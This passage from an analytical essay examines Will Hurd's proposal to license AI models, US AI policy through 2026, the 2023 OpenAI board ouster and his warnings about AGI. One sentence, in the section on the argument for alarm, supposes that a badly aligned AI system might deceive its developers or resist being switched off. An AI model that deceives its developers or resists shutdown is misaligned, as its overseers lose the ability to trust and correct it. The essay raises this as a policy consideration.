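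The other main objection is that permits would delay American companies and help China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) made this argument about the Trump administration's limits on new models, which it said could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Hurd takes the race with China just as seriously. He answered in the Harvard interview that permits should be fast and should not apply to training, so research could continue while NIST reviewed a finished model. He also said that Europe was legislating faster and "setting the terms", which suggests that the United States could lose influence by not regulating. He proposed export controls separately and did not present them as a way to make up for delays at home, though he could argue that they would slow China down.

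How much this objection matters depends on the length of the delay, which Hurd never specified. A two-week wait would probably do little harm to a company with a lead of several months, but a year-long wait could wipe out that lead.

### US policy since 2023

The federal government at first moved away from Hurd's position. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025 and followed what the Hoover Institution (2026) calls a "light touch" policy. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a similar framework and a bill that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. Hurd, by contrast, wanted companies to apply for permission to release a model, and had said no AI company should get exemptions. Meanwhile, states passed their own laws, and safety and transparency rules for frontier developers took effect in California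 and New York in 2026.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 brought federal policy closer to prior review. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The NSA therefore has the central role that Hurd wanted for NIST, while officials only have to consult NIST. The order is narrower than his proposal because it covers only cyber capabilities. But it would apply to a limited release like that of Mythos Preview, because the government's access comes before trusted partners get the model.

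The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considered this the order's main failing, because Trump had created the structure for a workable system without making it compulsory.

Events soon made it look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes Trump, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single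 one created it. Conner, who wrote that piece, uses the same description in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

In the GPT-5.6 case, twelve days passed between the limited launch and the reported approval, which supports Hurd's view that a review can be quick. But this is only one case, and a small company without OpenAI's access to the White House might wait longer.

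The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Conner warned that a president could use such a system to favour friendly companies and punish others, and called for public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Hurd's outline has none of these protections and would let the White House write the definition that decides who needs a permit.

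Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. A power to block models is weaker than the permit requirement Hurd proposed, because it lets developers go ahead unless the government steps in, rather than making them wait for NIST's approval.

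## The AGI warning and the verdict on OpenAI, from November 2023

On 17 November 2023, more than five months after Hurd left OpenAI's board, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chair. They put the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, temporarily in charge and said Altman had been "not consistently candid" with them, according to *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023). They gave no public examples.

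More than 90 percent of the employees then signed a letter threatening to quit, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman has claimed that he at first meant to accept the decision. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, points out that the New Yorker's reporting suggests otherwise, since Altman flew home to San Francisco that day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Within five days he was chief executive again. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board and Adam D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

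### Hurd's verdict

Hurd seems to have made no public comment on the ouster in November or December. Reid Hoffman, another former director, told a Wired conference that he had no idea why the directors did it, as IBTimes UK's *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure* reported. Hurd gave his view on 30 January 2024, in his article for Politico Magazine and on the POLITICO Tech podcast. According to the summary of the episode, *Will Hurd on his time at Open AI* (2024), he warned that AI is too powerful to leave to a few Silicon Valley players.

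In *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, he called the affair a "governance debacle" and wrote that "we still don't really know why the board did what they did". He asked whether four people should be able to "run a $90 billion company into the ground" and whether OpenAI's structure was too complicated. He didn't answer either question, though his wording of the first strongly suggests he thought the answer was no.

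This was an odd complaint from a former director of a charity whose directors answered to its mission, not its investors. A director who believed the chief executive was misleading the board might have had a duty to remove him even if investors lost money. Hurd could reasonably object that the four directors handled the dismissal badly, but he objected to their having the power at all, and he had served for two years on a board with the same power. He also didn't mention that his own departure had helped make four votes enough to remove the chief executive.

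OpenAI survived, and by the time of the Musk trial in 2026 it was worth $852 billion, more than nine times Hurd's figure, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The four directors turned out to have much less power than he feared, because they could dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last when the staff opposed it.

### The reasons that emerged

Hurd was only partly right that the reasons were unknown. The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour on the day they dismissed him. In December Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the issue was trust and not AI safety, but declined to go into detail, as Fortune (2023) reported. She also accused OpenAI of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back. In January 2024 the public still didn't know of specific incidents. Several that have since become public, including the ChatGPT launch and the disputed approvals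 for GPT-4, date from Hurd's own time on the board, so he was better placed than most people to guess what the directors had in mind.

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The review ended in March 2024, and OpenAI published only a summary. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They had acted quickly, without warning important partners or letting Altman respond. OpenAI then returned Altman to the board and appointed three more directors with experience of running large organisations, according to the announcement that thezvi reproduced.

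The finding about product safety needs qualifying. Toner agrees that no dangerous product prompted the decision, but she distrusted Altman's information about safety, among other things. A board can lose confidence in a chief executive's safety reports without thinking any specific model is about to cause harm.

At the 2026 trial, Toner testified that one starting point for Altman's dismissal was Sutskever confiding his concerns, according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, Bloomberg Government reported. His concerns therefore date to around November 2022, when he and Hurd were both directors. There is no indication that he shared them with Hurd.

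Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her evidence carries some weight because she ran the company's technology and was not one of the four who dismissed him. Altman called himself honest and blamed "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The verdict in OpenAI's favour doesn't settle this dispute, because the jury was not considering whether the directors had good grounds to dismiss him.

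Hurd's other question, about complexity, was partly answered in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The new structure is simpler for investors, who now hold ordinary shares instead of rights to a capped profit. But the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, so there are still two boards.

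A small group also still has a great deal of power. The foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and in late 2025 it had four members, the same number that had dismissed Altman. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and went to OpenAI's launch party in 2015, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, joined both boards and the committee in September 2026. He had advised the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the agency Hurd wanted to issue permits. The committee may now be better at judging models than the board of 2023 was, but its members still answer to OpenAI's foundation and not to the public.

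### "The whims of a few people"

Hurd's main conclusion from the ouster was that the governance of AGI "can't be left to the whims of a few people". Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion four months later. In the Economist on 26 May 2024, they argued that because of the pull of profit, OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not protect the public without regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). But McCauley testified in 2026 that she was "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined in 2018, the Piedmont Exedra reported.

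All three former directors therefore want government to set rules from outside, and their reasons partly overlap. Hurd warns in his article that "intense market pressure" to be first could lead developers to favour the lax regulation that software and social media companies had enjoyed. Toner and McCauley make a similar point about profit.

Hurd and the two former directors, Toner and McCauley, draw opposite lessons from the ouster, however. Hurd saw four directors with too much power over a valuable company. Toner and McCauley were two of those four, and in their experience the directors had too little power to overcome commercial interests and the staff's loyalty to Altman. Hurd's complaint suggests making it harder for directors to dismiss a chief executive, while theirs suggests giving directors more independence and better information. Outside regulation would help with either problem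 because it would not depend on who won a boardroom fight.

Another episode from that month supports Toner and McCauley. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, had given up his shares when he left OpenAI so that its exit agreement would not bind him. According to Fortune (2024), Altman admitted that the company's documents had contained a provision for taking back departing employees' equity and said he was embarrassed by it, though OpenAI had never used it. Outsiders can hardly judge how well a company governs itself if former employees risk losing money by criticising it.

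In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for "shared safety standards" and "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI can become relative to people, according to *OpenAI leaders urge guardrails so humans 'remain in control'* (Parks, 2026). But a month earlier, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a political group Brockman had helped fund was spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions. Hurd, Toner and McCauley could all cite this as a reason not to let the company decide which rules apply to it.

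### What Hurd means by AGI

Hurd's warning depends on what he means by AGI, and he has used several definitions. In the Politico article, he says AGI can "understand, learn and apply intelligence to a wide range of problems", including ones it was not trained for, and will be "indistinguishable from human cognition".

Hurd gives two more definitions of AGI in the essay on his website. He first says it has the versatility of human intelligence and treats it as another name for "artificial super intelligence", a term that usually means AI far beyond human ability. He later defines it as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's charter.

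These are very different standards. GPT-4 could already write code, translate and answer exam questions across many subjects, so it arguably met the first half of the article's definition, but it fell well short of the second. A system could also outperform people at most paid work without thinking like a person or coming close to superintelligence.

Hurd substantially updated the essay on 7 January 2024. The text now calls him a former director and includes a picture made with DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in autumn 2023, so he may have written its definitions after he left the board. Even if they are older, he had not abandoned them by the time of the article, because he left them in the essay when he updated it only 23 days before Politico published the article.

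He also moves between AGI and ordinary AI when he describes the benefits. To support the claim that AGI will transform industries, he cites a 2017 estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI in general could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030.

### The argument for alarm

The warning takes up only a few paragraphs of the Politico article. Hurd regarded GPT-4 as the first step towards AGI. He thought AGI would be a "powerful tool and weapon" that could help with climate change and medicine. He also thought America's adversaries were pursuing it "without ethical or human considerations", and that if unchecked, it could have consequences "as impactful and irreversible as those of nuclear war". He concluded that guard rails were urgently needed.

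Hurd's early alarm about GPT-4 looks more reasonable now than it did in 2023. AI systems have since become much more capable, and faster than most specialists expected. Kolter said in 2025 that very few people, even in machine learning, had anticipated the current state of the field. This progress doesn't prove that GPT-4's successors will lead to AGI by every definition.

Hurd's case for the step from AGI to catastrophe is much weaker. He asks how to make sure that AGI is not "an extinction-level event", but he doesn't describe how it could become one or estimate how likely that is. The closest he comes is mentioning "valid concerns of robots taking over the world" in the essay, without explaining them. The dangers he does explain there are lost jobs, wealth concentrated among a few "AI tycoons", and Chinese propaganda, which could all be serious but wouldn't kill everyone.

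His definition makes the gap harder to fill. The world already has eight billion human minds, so one more that is indistinguishable from them would not obviously be comparable to nuclear war. The danger would have to come from something else, such as millions of copies working at high speed, or an AGI that designs a much more capable successor. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin described the second idea as part of a common story in Washington, in which whoever gets to AGI first will use it for recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI builds better AI. Hurd may have had this in mind, but he didn't write it.

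The missing mechanism matters because different dangers need different remedies. If the worry is that a terrorist will ask a chatbot for help making a pathogen, testing before public release makes sense. If a badly aligned system might deceive its developers or resist being switched off, the danger begins inside the laboratory, before Hurd's permit would apply. If the worry is China's government, an American permit would not restrain it.

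Hurd's claim about adversaries is also too sweeping. Since August 2023 China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules largely serve the Communist Party's control of information, so they don't prove good intentions. But they were closer to Hurd's permit than anything in American federal law when he wrote, and like his permit, they leave out systems that never reach the public. The idea of a race is also open to question. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, the host doubted that anyone could be said to have won the race for electricity, another technology with uses throughout the economy.

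### The nuclear comparison

At a New Hampshire town hall in July 2023, before the ouster, Hurd likened AI to nuclear fission and said that the government should monitor it as closely as nuclear power. He had some relevant experience from the CIA, where his work included disrupting attempts to smuggle nuclear materials into the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' biography, *William Hurd*.

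The comparison works best for technology with both peaceful and military uses. Fission can be used in power plants or bombs, and a model that finds software flaws can help people defend a network or attack it. Hurd is also right that competition can push each side to move faster than it would like.

The nuclear comparison works less well as evidence of how bad AGI would be. By 1945 the world had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and physicists could explain why. Nobody has seen an AGI catastrophe, and Hurd offers no theory to take the place of that experience. Nuclear war also requires someone to decide to launch the weapons, whereas much of the worry about alignment is that an AI system could cause harm that nobody chose.

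The two technologies also differ in how they can be controlled. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and which inspectors can measure, whereas a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chips used for training, and Hurd's support for export controls fits that comparison better than his permit does. The best argument for his word "irreversible", which he doesn't make, is that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once copies have spread.

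Hurd compares the harm AGI could do to nuclear war, but he models his remedy on the regulation of nuclear power. Licensing makes reactors safer, but to prevent nuclear war governments have relied on deterrence, arms control treaties and direct lines of communication with their enemies. The House resolution that Hurd sponsored in 2020 supported talks with China and Russia on AI safety. In his 2024 article, he calls AGI a "global concern" but proposes only domestic rules. He may doubt that agreements with adversaries work, since he opposed the nuclear deal with Iran while in Congress, but he doesn't discuss the question.

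### Work and statements since 2024

The Politico article is still Hurd's fullest published statement on AGI. Since publishing it, he has worked mainly for companies that build or sell advanced technology, and has spoken publicly mostly about adopting it.

In July 2024 Hurd joined the board of Personal AI, which makes "digital twins" of experts for law firms, hospitals and other regulated businesses. Personal AI (2024) quoted him in its announcement as saying that its focus on privacy and ownership was important for organisations that want to adopt AI responsibly. That October CHAOS Industries, a defence technology company, made him its chief strategy officer.

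Hurd returned to Politico's podcast a week after Donald Trump's second inauguration. He had run against Trump and had not supported his return to office, but he saw "a lot of common ground on tech", according to the summary of POLITICO Tech's *Former Rep. Will Hurd on Trump's tech agenda* (2025). Trump had just revoked Biden's AI order, which Hurd had criticised as too weak, but the summary doesn't mention the order or permits. In the notes for a May interview, Coffee with Ken's *American Reboot* (2025), the host calls Hurd an early voice for "smart AI regulation" that does not stifle innovation.

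The Williamson County Sun's *How AI can affect warfare, education* gives a fuller account of his later views. It covers a chamber of commerce lunch in Georgetown, Texas, on 18 September. The newspaper gives no year, but it must have been 2025, the only September that Hurd spent at CHAOS. He urged the government to use AI for defence and for routine work such as renewing passports. He pointed to Ukraine's and Israel's use of AI in war and to CHAOS's AI-powered radars and autonomous drones. He said that China required AI lessons from the age of six and that American children needed access to tools like ChatGPT.

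"Technological innovation is not asking for permission," he told the audience. He was describing how quickly the technology was arriving, not arguing against regulation, and he had previously proposed that developers ask for permission. The newspaper reports nothing from him about permits, alignment or catastrophe. He said that the pace of change was "hyperbolic" and would approach infinity at some point. If he believes that, the case for testing systems early is stronger than it was in 2024, yet the advice he drew from it was to embrace AI and be ready.

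CHAOS stood to gain from faster military adoption of AI, so Hurd had a commercial interest in part of what he recommended. But he had already called for faster adoption in his 2023 campaign plan, so his job doesn't explain the view.

Hurd has since moved to ICON, a Texas company that builds with 3D printers and robots. On 14 April 2026, the company announced ICON Prime, a new unit for military and space work, with Hurd as president (Axios, *Austin 3D firm Icon hires Will Hurd*, 2026). His job is to lead the unit's strategy and its partnerships with government. ICON hopes to put up buildings on the Moon.
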